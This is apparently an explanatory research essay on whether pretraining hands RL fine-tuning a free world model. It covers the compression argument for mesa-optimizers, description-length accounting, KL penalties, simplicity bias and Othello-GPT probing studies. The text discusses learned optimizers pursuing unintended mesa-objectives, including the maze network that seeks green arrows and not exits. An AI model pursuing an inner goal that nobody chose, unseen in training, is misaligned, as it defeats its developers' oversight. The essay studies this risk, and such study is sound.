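# Pretrained predictive models as a free world model for reinforcement-learning fine-tuning

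## What does it mean for pretraining to supply a free world model?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers first pretrain the network to predict the next token across a very large body of data, which produces the base model. They then train the base model further to follow instructions, solve problems or carry out tasks.

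A network trained only to predict text may have learned an internal model of how the world works. If so, a system that later learns to act can use that world model without learning it again, and in this sense the model is free. AI safety researchers care about this because a world model may be the hardest part to build of a system that plans, and such a system might plan toward a goal that nobody chose for it.

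### The two training stages

*RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) gives the usual order as pretraining, then supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning (RL). Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning typically share an objective: on a fixed dataset, minimize a loss that increases as the network assigns a lower probability to the actual next token. In RL, the model produces its own outputs, and a human rater, another model, or an automatic check (such as whether a program passes its tests) scores them. An algorithm then adjusts the network to make high-scoring outputs more likely. RL fine-tuning applies this training to a base model, with or without a supervised step in between.

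According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, developers spent 2018 to 2023 mostly scaling up pretraining, which OpenAI increased by a factor of a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4. They then turned to large amounts of RL on pretrained models. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, from the industry analysts SemiAnalysis, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o. If the analysts are right, several generations of products reused the same base model, which is roughly what "free" means here.

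### Policies and world models

A policy is the rule by which a system maps what it observes to what it does. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes it as

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t, g),$$

where $h_t$ is the history of observations and actions up to time $t$, $g$ is the task, and $\pi$ gives a probability for each action $a_t$. For a language model the history is the text so far and the action is the next token.

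Two policies can produce the same actions in very different ways. A search policy predicts the results of possible actions and uses some criterion to choose among them, as a chess program does when it plays out lines of moves. A lookup policy stores responses, or narrow rules, for the situations it meets, as a chess player might memorize openings. Most real systems probably mix the two.

A search policy needs a world model to predict results. As a working definition, a world model is internal structure that represents the state of an environment and supports predictions of how it changes. Usage varies widely, and *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) notes that the term has no precise definition. Zhu defines it broadly as any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that helps with understanding, prediction or decisions. The survey *World Models*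 (2026) also requires the model to capture how the environment depends on an agent's actions.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, ask for less about actions and more about what happens inside the network. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose control network turns camera images into motor commands. The network has a world model if a simple function of its internal activity recovers the robot's position on a floor plan. To exclude trivial cases, they also require that no similarly simple function recover the position from the raw camera image, because then the network would have learned nothing. They leave the effects of actions to later work. That omission matters for a search policy, because search requires predicting where each move would take the robot as well as knowing where it is.

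### Mesa-optimizers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) is the source of much of the vocabulary for planning systems that arise in training. It defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents. Behaviour alone doesn't show whether a system is an optimizer. A bottle cap, for example, holds water in a bottle without running any search, because its designer did the searching.

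The training process is an optimizer too, because it searches for network weights that perform well. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer. When it produces a network that runs its own optimization process, that network is a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" as the opposite of "meta"), and the objective of the inner process is the mesa-objective. Programmers write down the reward but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever inner criterion happened to give good results in training.

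In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Evan Hubinger illustrated the danger with a network that learns to solve small mazes, each with a green arrow at the exit. Its developers then put it in larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle. A network that seeks exits and a network that seeks green arrows behave identically in training and differ only in the larger mazes. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that training selects mostly on behaviour, so it seemed odd to put so much weight on how simple the network is internally. Hubinger agreed that training selects this way, but replied that behaviour in training cannot distinguish these two networks, or a network that searches from one that runs on heuristics. Which one training finds must therefore depend on its inductive biases, which are its tendencies to favour some solutions over others that perform equally well. One of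 these is simplicity bias, a tendency to find solutions that are simple by some measure.

Real networks may not fit neatly into either category. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* predicts that current networks use heuristics that approximate parts of an optimization process without containing a clean search, much as an experienced player's intuitions condense years of working through moves.

### The compression argument

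The case for mesa-optimizers rests on simplicity bias. Hubinger and colleagues observe that some tasks demand very complex behaviour. They argue that training favours simple solutions because developers may penalize complexity explicitly, network architectures fit simple functions more readily, and a network of limited size has less room for complicated solutions. Training is therefore more likely to find a compact way of producing the complex behaviour, where one exists. Search is compact because the network can store a method for working out what to do instead of storing what to do in every case.

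How much this saves depends on the task. Chess, Go and shogi have enormous numbers of positions, but one strategy, tree search guided by heuristics, plays well in all three. Tic-tac-toe needs only a few rules, so search adds little. A classifier that must reproduce random labels has no structure to exploit.

Their simplest example is a single long maze. The learned algorithm receives the maze and must output a path from start to finish. It could contain a list of every turn, which gets longer as the maze does, or a general path-finding procedure, which stays the same length for any maze. A training process that selected strongly enough for short programs might therefore arrive at a program that can solve any maze, even though it was trained on only one.

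### What the path-finder has to know

The maze in this example is given as input, so the path-finder can read the layout when it runs, and the network doesn't have to store any of it. Hubinger and colleagues note that a mesa-optimizer needs less prior information about its environment if it can determine the important features at runtime. The difficulty arises when the input doesn't describe the environment.

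Suppose the policy sees only the corridor around it. It can still explore by trial and error, but each wrong turn may reduce its reward. To compare routes before setting out, it needs the layout stored somewhere. A square maze of 100 by 100 cells has 19,800 places where an inner wall may or may not stand, so a plain record of the layout takes 19,800 bits. A route of 2,000 steps, with at most three ways to go at each step, takes about 3,170 bits. Suppose the path-finder takes 2,000 bits (an invented figure, but the exact value matters little). Search then takes 21,800 bits, nearly seven times as much as the list of turns it was supposed to compress.

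The argument still holds in some cases. If the policy must learn many routes through the same maze, one map is enough for all of them, and with these numbers search becomes more efficient once there are seven separate routes. The comparison therefore depends on how much behaviour a single world model can support. But in a rich environment the model may be very large. A system that negotiates contracts or repairs software needs to know how people respond to offers or what a change to a file will break, and it can't observe most of this when it starts work.

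A companion argument by Hubinger and colleagues has the same soft spot. They imagine an environment with $N$ instances, each of which needs its own policy. Training has $P$ bits of optimization power to spend, where one bit halves the set of remaining candidates. It can spend $f(x)$ of them on building a network that applies $x$ bits of search whenever it runs, and it spreads the remainder over the instances. Each instance then receives

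$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

An extra bit of search is worthwhile as long as it takes training fewer than $N$ bits to build, so more varied environments favour search. The model assumes that $f$ hardly depends on $N$, because optimization is a general algorithm that looks the same in any environment. This is plausible for the search procedure but much less so for the knowledge it searches over, which may grow with every new kind of instance.

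### The reply from pretraining

If the base model already contains a world model, RL fine-tuning does not have to build one. What matters then is how many additional bits are needed to describe a policy given the base model. In the maze example, the stored layout no longer counts toward the total. Search now takes 2,000 bits and the list of turns takes 3,170, so search is the shorter description from the first route onward.

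"Free" refers only to this additional work of description. Pretraining takes a lot of compute, and so does running a search each time the system acts.

An early version of the idea appears in Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018), which divided an agent into two networks. The large one learned a model of the environment without supervision, and a small controller then learned to perform a task using that model. They reported that this let the agent learn a "highly compact policy". Because they had designed the division, they knew which network held the world model and which learned to act, whereas a language model's knowledge of the world does not come in a separate part.

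A looser version, found in forum discussions of how language models work, is that most of the effort in learning to act in a rich domain goes into acquiring the relevant concepts, and comparatively little into picking out the useful ones afterwards. Its proponents point out that pretraining has taken far more computation than fine-tuning, and that RL made little progress in rich domains before it could start from pretrained language models. This evidence is suggestive at best, because computation is not the same as description length and RL's share of the computation has been rising.

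### Three claims inside the reply

The reply bundles together claims that could easily come apart.

**The base model contains a usable world model.** According to Zhu, learning to predict internet text can implicitly teach a model how actions change things, because the text is full of events, actions and their consequences. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* nevertheless describes the empirical findings as mixed, and good predictions do not prove that a model contains a world model. Li and colleagues observe that a table of move sequences could predict every next position in tic-tac-toe without containing anything we would call a model of the game. To be usable, a world model must also let a planner predict what would follow from an action it has not taken.

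**Fine-tuning reuses that world model.** One reason to expect this is that training proceeds by small adjustments. Hubinger and colleagues note that such a process can reach a complicated algorithm only along a path where performance improves more or less steadily, and that a search procedure might need much of its machinery in place before it yields any benefit. A base model that can already predict consequences would supply some of that machinery from the start. But fine-tuning doesn't have to use it. Surface habits may be enough to earn reward, and a policy that relies on them would leave the network's knowledge of the world unused.

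**A free world model favours search over other policies.** The conclusion about mesa-optimizers rests on this claim, which does not follow from the other two. A pretrained world model shortens every policy that can use it, not only search. In the maze, a policy with access to the map could also store a rule such as "keep left until the fountain", which may be shorter than both the turn list and the path-finder. Even if the base model contains the world model and fine-tuning reuses it, the resulting system could still be very capable while following rules like this and having no mesa-objective.

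Shortness may also matter less than the argument supposes. Joe Carlsmith, who has examined simplicity arguments about AI goals, complains that people are often vague about what they mean by simplicity and how training is supposed to select for it. The essay *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* argues that modern training looks for the best approximate solution within a fixed budget of computation and memory, and that search uses up some of this budget when a better set of heuristics could have used it instead. Hubinger and colleagues accept part of this, since they expect a penalty on running time to disfavor mesa-optimizers, although they expect a penalty on description length to favor them. The essay allows that search may still do better in domains with few regularities to exploit. Its example is an agent in randomized mazes, which suggests that the maze is close to the most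 favorable case for the compression argument.

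## How is the description cost of a world model counted?

In the maze, it was easy to count the bits in a layout, a path-finder or a list of turns. A neural network needs a more general measure, usually Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints $x$ and then halts. A million zeros have very low complexity, because a short loop prints them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits, because the program has to contain the flips.

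*Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) contrasts Kolmogorov complexity with Shannon's information theory, which gives the average number of bits needed to encode messages from a known random source. Kolmogorov complexity applies to a single object and requires no source, so it suits a trained network, whose weights are one long string of bits.

The conditional form, $K(x \mid y)$, is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ when it can also read $y$. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates the difference with *Hamlet*. A reader who doesn't know the play needs the full text, or a compressed file and the software to unpack it. A computer with internet access needs only a one-line download command. For someone who has memorized the play, the words "Text of Hamlet" are enough.

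No algorithm can compute either form of $K$ for every string. The length of any program that prints $x$ is an upper bound on $K(x)$, but we usually can't rule out a shorter program. $K$ also depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant, because a program written in one language can run in another if an interpreter is included. Theorists write this constant as $O(1)$ and mostly ignore it, which is harmless when the strings are very long but less so when two candidates differ by a few thousand bits.

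### The chain rule

Let "base" stand for the base model's weights and "policy" for the policy that comes out of fine-tuning. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* is one of many works that state the rule connecting them, which *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives in a form equivalent to

$$K(\text{base}, \text{policy}) = K(\text{base}) + K(\text{policy} \mid \text{base}^*) + O(1).$$

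Here $K(\text{base}, \text{policy})$ is the length of the shortest program that prints both, and $\text{base}^*$ is the shortest program that prints the base model. We can print both by running $\text{base}^*$ to get the base model, then running the shortest program that builds the policy from it, so $K(\text{base}, \text{policy})$ is at most the sum of the two programs' lengths. The other half of the rule is a theorem that no program printing both is shorter than this sum by more than a constant.

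The rule uses $\text{base}^*$, the shortest program that prints the base model, instead of the base model itself because the program also provides its own length, $K(\text{base})$. *Information Decomposition Diagrams Applied beyond Shannon Entropy* (2022) explains that this is the only difference. Given the base model and that length, a computer can find a shortest program by running all programs of that length in parallel until one prints the base model. Without the length, the rule still holds up to a term that grows with the logarithm of the complexity, which is a few dozen bits for a base model whose shortest description is 100 billion bits long.

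"Free" applies only to $K(\text{policy} \mid \text{base}^*)$. The total description length still includes $K(\text{base})$, and all of that information remains in the finished system. Pretraining adds it once, however many policies developers later train on the same base model.

Pretraining can justify the bits needed to describe a world model because there is so much text to predict, while a few thousand RL tasks offer no comparable saving. A model that gives the next token probability $p$ can encode that token in about $\log_2 (1/p)$ bits, so better prediction shortens the encoding. If a world model takes a million bits to describe and saves a hundredth of a bit per token, it saves 100 billion bits over 10 trillion tokens, or 100,000 times the length of its description.

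How large is the discount? For any policy it is

$$K(\text{policy}) - K(\text{policy} \mid \text{base}^*),$$

which is, up to a constant, the algorithmic mutual information between policy and base model: the bits of description that the two have in common. The discount varies from policy to policy: a base model that contains a superb model of chess takes nothing off the cost of a policy for folding laundry.

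Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define a version of the conditional cost that researchers can at least bound. They take a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, and ask for the shortest program $p$ that reaches the target when it can read the weights:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_p \{\, \text{length}(p) : \text{score}_T(p_\theta) \ge \delta \,\}.$$

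This measure fits RL better than $K(\text{policy} \mid \text{base}^*)$ does, since RL rewards any policy that scores well, not just a particular one. They found, for instance, that a 4,358-bit program was enough to bring one base model to 72.2% on a test of grade-school mathematics. This is good evidence that the description cost given a base model can be small, but it doesn't directly measure how much the base model reduced that cost. Measuring the discount would also require the cost without any model, which they couldn't estimate because that would mean finding the shortest program that solves the task from nothing.

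### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, a policy has to act well in $n$ different situations. A lookup policy stores 10 bits per situation, or $10n$ bits in total. A search policy needs 1,000,000 bits for its world model, 10,000 for the search procedure and 50 for the goal, a total of 1,010,050 bits for any $n$.

If the world model must be described from scratch, search has the shorter description once $10n$ exceeds 1,010,050, or above 101,005 situations. If the base model already supplies the world model, search takes only 10,050 additional bits and is shorter above 1,005 situations. The pretrained world model therefore lowers the threshold by a factor of about 100.

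This assumes that the search procedure can use the base model's world model as it stands. A chess program can, because a programmer has written a function that takes a position and a move and returns the next position. A language model has no such function, so a search procedure has to put a hypothetical situation into the network, get a prediction out in a form that it can compare with others, and repeat this for the next action. Call the description of that machinery the connection cost, $c$. With $W$ for the part of the world model that still needs describing, $S$ for the search procedure, $G$ for the goal and $b$ for the bits per lookup entry, search is shorter when

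$$n > \frac{W + S + G + c}{b}.$$

Every 10 bits of connection cost raise the threshold by one situation. At $c = 20{,}000$, search needs more than 3,005 situations. At $c = 1{,}000{,}000$, the threshold is back at 101,005, because connecting the world model then takes as many bits as building one.

The base model may also shorten the lookup policy. If a good response is among the model's four most likely ones, a lookup entry can identify it with 2 bits instead of 10.

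| What the base model supplies | Search policy (bits) | Lookup policy (bits per situation) | Search is shorter above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,010,050 | 10 | 101,005 situations |
| World model | 10,050 | 10 | 1,005 |
| World model, connection costs 20,000 | 30,050 | 10 | 3,005 |
| World model, and shorter lookup entries | 10,050 | 2 | 5,025 |
| World model, connection costs 20,000, and shorter lookup entries | 30,050 | 2 | 15,025 |

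With both corrections, search still needs far fewer situations than search from scratch, but about fifteen times as many as the simple version of the argument implies. These results depend on inputs whose real values nobody knows.

The example may be wrong to calculate total description length by adding up the world model, search procedure and goal. Carlsmith traces this sum to a toy analysis by Hubinger and suspects that it fits only "clean" goal-directed systems. In a messier network, a different goal might require different kinds of reasoning, which would also change the description length of the search procedure.

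### How many bits can fine-tuning add?

Although nobody can compute $K(\text{policy} \mid \text{base}^*)$, there is a simple way to bound it from above. Fine-tuning is a computation. Someone who has the base weights, the training code, the random seed, the training data and the rewards can run it again and arrive at the same tuned weights. Those ingredients therefore amount to a description of the tuned weights:

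$$K(\text{tuned} \mid \text{base}) \le \ell(\text{code}) + \ell(\text{seed}) + \ell(\text{data}) + \ell(\text{rewards}) + O(1),$$

where $\ell$ is the length in bits after compression. The policy costs no more than the weights that implement it, and often less, since many settings of the weights produce the same policy.

The model's own outputs during training don't appear in the bound, even though RL produces enormous numbers of them, because the weights and the seed determine them. Rewards count when they come from human raters. If an automatic check produces the rewards, it's enough to count the check's code and any reference answers it uses.

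Suppose the training code takes a million bits and the seed takes 64. With 20,000 prompts at 500 bits each and a million pass-or-fail judgments from human raters at one bit each, the total is about 12 million bits, or 1.5 megabytes. A model with seven billion 16-bit weights takes up 112 billion bits. Fine-tuning may have changed every weight, but the changes contain at most about 12 million bits of information, roughly a ten-thousandth of the model's size.

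Vergara-Browne and colleagues use the same idea for supervised fine-tuning. One of their programs stores the training examples, compressed with the help of the base model's predictions, and repeats the fine-tuning each time it runs. They also use the idea to criticize work that compresses a fine-tuning update to about one bit per weight and presents this as small. Their smallest model has about 3 billion parameters and their largest dataset takes up about 30 million bits, so even one bit per parameter is about a hundred times more information than the update could have gained from the data.

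The bound constrains lookup policies. If each entry needs 10 bits that the base model can't supply, 12 million bits of training can fill at most 1.2 million entries. A tuned model that did well in many more situations than that would have to be using something more compact than a lookup table. That could be search, but it could equally be a set of general rules or knowledge that the base model already had.

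The bound constrains world models much less. Twelve million bits is more than enough to specify the million-bit world model in the example, so the bound can't show that RL reused the base model's knowledge instead of learning its own. Some environments also have very short descriptions. The rules of chess fit on a page, and a short program can generate any number of mazes. Training on such an environment might produce a detailed world model whose description length, given the training code, is tiny. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't count running time, so this holds even if the training program runs for months on thousands of processors. The case that a pretrained model greatly shortens the description is strongest where no short simulator exists, as with how people respond to an offer.

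Parallel hardware may add numbers in a different order from run to run, and the resulting rounding errors can make two runs drift apart. A strict count would have to include these errors, which could loosen the bound a great deal, although it's hard to see how a network could learn anything about the world from rounding noise.

### The KL penalty as a code length

RL fine-tuning often includes a term that does look like a price on added information: a penalty for moving away from the base model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, write the objective as

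$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}[r(x)] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi, \pi_0).$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the base model's distribution over outputs, $\pi$ is the tuned model's, $r(x)$ is the reward for output $x$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which in bits is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{\pi_0(x)} - \log_2 \frac{1}{\pi(x)}\right].$$

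A code designed for the base model uses about $\log_2 (1/\pi_0(x))$ bits for output $x$, so likelier outputs get shorter codewords. A code designed for the tuned model uses about $\log_2 (1/\pi(x))$ bits. The KL divergence is therefore the expected number of extra bits per output from encoding the tuned model's outputs with the base model's code. If the base model opens one reply in eight with an apology, the tuned model does so in every reply, and nothing else changes, the divergence is 3 bits per reply.

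Korbak and colleagues show that this objective has a Bayesian meaning. Define a target distribution

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The base model acts as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates for the whole course of an agent's actions, takes only a few steps. Solve the definition for the reward, which gives $r(x) = \beta\,[\log \pi^*(x) - \log \pi_0(x) + \log Z]$, and put this into the objective. The terms in $\pi_0$ cancel, leaving

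$$J(\pi) = -\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z.$$

(These logarithms are natural, which only changes the unit.) Since $Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, the best policy is $\pi^*$, which makes the remaining divergence zero.

For example, suppose a base model gives reply A with probability 0.9 and reply B with probability 0.1. If A earns a reward of 0, B earns a reward of 1, and $\beta$ is set so that $e^{1/\beta} = 9$, the weights become $0.9 \times 1$ and $0.1 \times 9$, so the tuned model gives each reply half of the time. Encoding its outputs using the base model takes an average of about 0.74 extra bits per output. Without the penalty, the best policy would give reply B every time. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, because plain reward maximization puts all the probability on the highest-scoring output, however diverse the base model was. An output that the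 base model never produces keeps probability zero in $\pi^*$, whatever its reward.

The result describes the ideal endpoint of training, and a real network may not reach it or be able to represent $\pi^*$ exactly. Korbak and colleagues also admit that their account doesn't explain why reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence in actual training runs. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit KL penalties often make little difference in practice compared with stopping training once the divergence reaches a set limit.

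### Bits of behaviour and bits of weights

It's tempting to treat the KL penalty as a penalty on $K(\text{policy} \mid \text{base}^*)$, but the two can come apart by any amount.

If RL trains a model to write every reply backwards, the change takes very few bits to describe. But the base model hardly ever writes backwards, so under its code the penalty might be hundreds of extra bits for every reply.

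Suppose a model has memorized 10,000 random 20-bit codes and prints each one in response to its own trigger phrase. Describing the codes takes at least 200,000 bits. If one prompt in a million contains a trigger, and the base model would have to guess the code, the KL divergence from the base model averages 20 bits divided by a million, or 0.00002 bits per prompt. The average is this small because KL divergence weights behaviour by how often it occurs, whereas description length counts every code once, however rarely it is used.

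The most important case for mesa-optimizers is two policies that behave identically. If a search policy and a lookup policy give every output the same probability, their KL penalties are exactly equal, even if one description is a hundred times longer than the other. In the Bayesian reading, the prior covers only the model's outputs, not the computation that produces them, so the penalty by itself gives no reason to expect search. At most, it has an indirect effect by keeping the weights near those of a base model whose internal mechanisms happen to suit one kind of policy better.

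### Does gradient descent look for short programs?

This arithmetic is useful for prediction only if training tends toward short descriptions. Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps, has no term for program length, so any preference for short descriptions must come from somewhere else. People also mean different things by such a preference.

Carlsmith distinguishes two notions of simplicity. "Re-writing simplicity", the notion Hubinger uses, is the length of the code needed to rewrite the network's algorithm in a language such as Python. "Parameter simplicity" is roughly the number of parameters the network uses for the algorithm. Carlsmith prefers parameter simplicity because parameters are limited during training, and an algorithm that needs fewer of them leaves more for other work that earns reward. He finds this the most convincing reason to expect any preference for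 simplicity, and it would apply to re-writing simplicity only to the extent that the two are correlated.

He also warns against calling a hypothesis simple merely because it is probable. Ebtekar and colleagues make the same point mathematically. Every probability distribution has a code that gives its most likely outcomes the shortest codewords, so any preference can be described as a preference for simplicity. The claim that training favours simple policies is therefore meaningful only if simplicity is measured independently of which policies training favours.

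The choice of language matters for the same reason. In the worked example, search given the world model takes 10,050 bits to describe. A language with built-in search might remove nearly all of the 10,000 bits that describe the search procedure, and the threshold would then fall from 1,005 situations to little more than 5. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count programs in Python and leave its libraries out of the count, so a search algorithm from a library would add about one line. Carlsmith says it isn't clear to him when such constants matter, but in this example the result of the comparison depends on them.

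Ebtekar and colleagues propose measuring a program's simplicity relative to all the information already available, rather than in absolute terms. In the pretraining argument, description cost is similarly measured relative to the base model. But no computer can run the optimal learner that Ebtekar and colleagues describe, and they present only preliminary evidence that frontier AI systems roughly approximate it. What gradient descent can easily reach from a given set of weights is a separate question.

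### Evidence from random networks

Experiments provide evidence for some kind of simplicity bias. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis studied small untrained networks. Each took seven yes-or-no inputs, passed them through two hidden layers of 40 neurons and gave one yes-or-no output. The inputs can take 128 combinations, so there are $2^{128}$ possible functions, and the network could express almost all of them. The researchers set the weights at random many times and recorded which function each setting produced. The functions that came up with high probability all had low Lempel–Ziv complexity, meaning that a standard compression method could greatly shorten the table of their outputs.

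Mingard, Rees, Valle-Pérez and Louis review this and related work in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) and conclude that deep networks have an intrinsic bias toward simple functions on such data. They add that the bias breaks down for some settings and activation functions that developers don't typically use. Trained networks inherit the bias from random ones if gradient descent behaves roughly like drawing random weights and keeping those that fit the data. Earlier work by Mingard and others supports this approximation.

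These experiments measure the complexity of a function's outputs, not of the algorithm that produces them. Two networks with the same outputs have the same Lempel–Ziv complexity, even if one searches for answers and the other looks them up. The bias could still distinguish a memorized table from a general procedure, because the two would give different answers outside the training data. But it can't favour one mechanism over another if they behave the same everywhere. The experiments also don't involve a pretrained model. Fine-tuning starts from one particular set of weights, and what is common among random networks may be rare near those weights.

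### Short programs or small weights?

Another objection is that training selects for something other than short programs. *What's General-Purpose Search* (johnswentworth, 2022) argues that training favors compact policies because a policy that needs fewer parameters leaves more of them free to vary, so it occupies a larger share of the possible weight settings and training is more likely to land on it. Ivan Vendrov, who wrote *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, disputed this in the comments. Developers commonly use weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. On his account, training therefore finds policies with a small weight norm (the overall size of the weights), and those needn't be short programs. He added that if so many parameters were free, it should be possible to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but in practice people managed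 a factor of about 2 before performance fell sharply.

Lucius Bushnaq replied that it would be a lot if even half of the directions in weight space were free, and that free directions need not align with individual parameters that someone could delete. He also had some mathematics suggesting that small norms and short programs might be nearly equivalent. Vendrov said this would change his mind if true.

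Later theory gives Bushnaq some support. In *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, Jacot (2025) shows that minimizing a certain norm of the parameters of residual networks, in which each layer adds its result to its input, nearly minimizes the size of the circuit that fits the data. But circuit size differs from program length, because a program can state a loop once and run it a thousand times, while a circuit needs new components for every pass. A preference for small circuits would therefore count against search that takes many steps, even when the search has a short description.

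Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, gets closer. He considers networks that apply the same layers over and over and store each weight at a fixed precision. For a function $f$ of high complexity, the smallest possible norm grows as

$$\frac{\lVert\theta\rVert_p^p}{\delta^p} \sim \frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)},$$

where $\theta$ is the list of weights, $\delta$ is now the spacing between allowed weight values, and $p$ says which norm is in use. The proof goes in both directions. A program can describe a network by listing its non-zero weights and their positions, and each position takes a logarithmic number of bits. Conversely, a network can store a program in the pattern of which weights are non-zero, and then execute it.

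The right-hand side increases with $K(f)$, so ranking policies by norm gives the same order as ranking them by program length once the numbers are large. The right-hand side is about 95,500 for a lookup policy of 2,000,000 bits and about 50,600 for the search policy of 1,010,050 bits. If Musat's setting described real training well, Vendrov's distinction would matter little.

The theorem concerns the smallest norm that exists, and Musat notes that it leaves out training dynamics, so gradient descent might never find the network with that norm. The theorem also doesn't support the argument from volume. Musat drew the weights of very wide looped networks independently at random and found that, in the limit, either small norms almost never occurred or almost all the networks produced no output. He calls these findings preliminary, but they suggest that the results for small Boolean networks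 may not carry over to networks that can run arbitrary programs.

In *Complexity Dynamics of Learning Systems*, DeMoss (2025) tracked the complexity of small networks as they trained on modular arithmetic. On this task, networks can first memorize the training examples and only much later start to get new ones right, a delayed improvement called grokking. To estimate complexity, he removed weight detail that made little difference to performance and compressed what remained. With regularization, such as weight decay, complexity rose while the network memorized and fell as it began to generalize. Without regularization, complexity stayed high and the network never generalized. So training can replace something like a lookup table with a more compact solution, though in these experiments that required regularization, and the solution was arithmetic rather than search.

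All of these results measure complexity from scratch, while the pretraining argument needs a preference for a small $K(\text{policy} \mid \text{base}^*)$. Ordinary weight decay, for example, pulls weights toward zero rather than toward their values in the base model. If fine-tuning went on long enough, a lookup policy could reduce its norm by letting the unused world model decay, while a search policy would have to keep the world model, which would then count toward its complexity. Short fine-tuning runs avoid this because the weights don't have time to move far. But a small movement of the weights is yet another measure of simplicity. A loop can be added to a program in one line, but a network might have to change a great many weights together before a loop did anything useful. Strengthening a habit the base model already has could take a much smaller change, even if the habit would need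 pages of code to write down.

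## Do models trained only to predict learn the world behind their data?

The worked example assumed that the base model already contained a world model worth a million bits. Whether prediction alone produces one is an empirical question. Researchers mostly study it in small networks trained on games or simulations, because they know the true state of the game or simulation at every step and can compare it with the network's internal representations.

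### Probes and interventions

Researchers first check that the network predicts well. They then train a probe, a small classifier that takes the network's activations (the numbers one layer passes to the next) and outputs some fact about the world, such as what is on a particular square of a board. If the probe is accurate on new games, the activations contain information about that fact. The last step is an intervention, in which researchers change the activations until the probe's output changes, let the network finish its computation, and check whether its predictions change to match.

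A successful probe shows that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. The moves of a board game determine the position, so a powerful enough probe could work out the position itself from a plain record of the moves. The network may also compute a fact in one layer and not use it in the next. Facts are often correlated too, and Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that when probes can recover several different descriptions of the state, their success doesn't show which one the network relies on.

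Two precautions reduce the risk that the probe computes the answer itself instead of reading it from the network's activations. Researchers can train the same probe on a network with random weights and see how much worse it does. They can also use a linear probe, which only takes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer and so can compute little itself. Neither precaution shows that the network uses the information. Li and colleagues' definition, the one with the robot vacuum cleaner, has a separate condition for use. A network uses a world model if we can split its computation into a part that produces the internal state and a part that computes the output from that state. Researchers can test this with interventions.

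### Othello-GPT

Othello is a two-player game on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must enclose one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the enclosed discs change colour. One move can therefore change squares some distance away, so working out the position from a list of moves takes some calculation.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on such lists. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square a player can fill (the other four start full). The tokens' encodings are random at first, so they give the network no information about the rules, or even about which squares are adjacent.

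One version of the Othello model trained on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves. Another trained on about 110,000 championship games between human experts. On new games, the synthetic version's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time and the championship version's 5.17%, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorizing whole games can't explain this. Every game of Othello begins with one of four moves, and when the researchers removed the training games that began with one of these, the error rate was still only 0.02%.

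Linear probes that classified each square as black, white or empty got at least 20% of the squares wrong, not much better than the roughly 27% they got wrong on a random network. A two-layer probe got only 1.7% wrong at its best, compared with about 26% on a random network. So training had made the position much easier for a two-layer probe to recover.

To intervene, Li and colleagues chose one square and adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe reported a different state for it. They had to repeat this in every layer from the fourth onward, because later layers partly restored the original position from information that the edit hadn't changed. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. Over 1,000 positions, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves missed, compared with 2.68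 without the edit. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the edited board, and the average was 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. These cases are more convincing because the network can't have learned its answers from games that passed through such a board.

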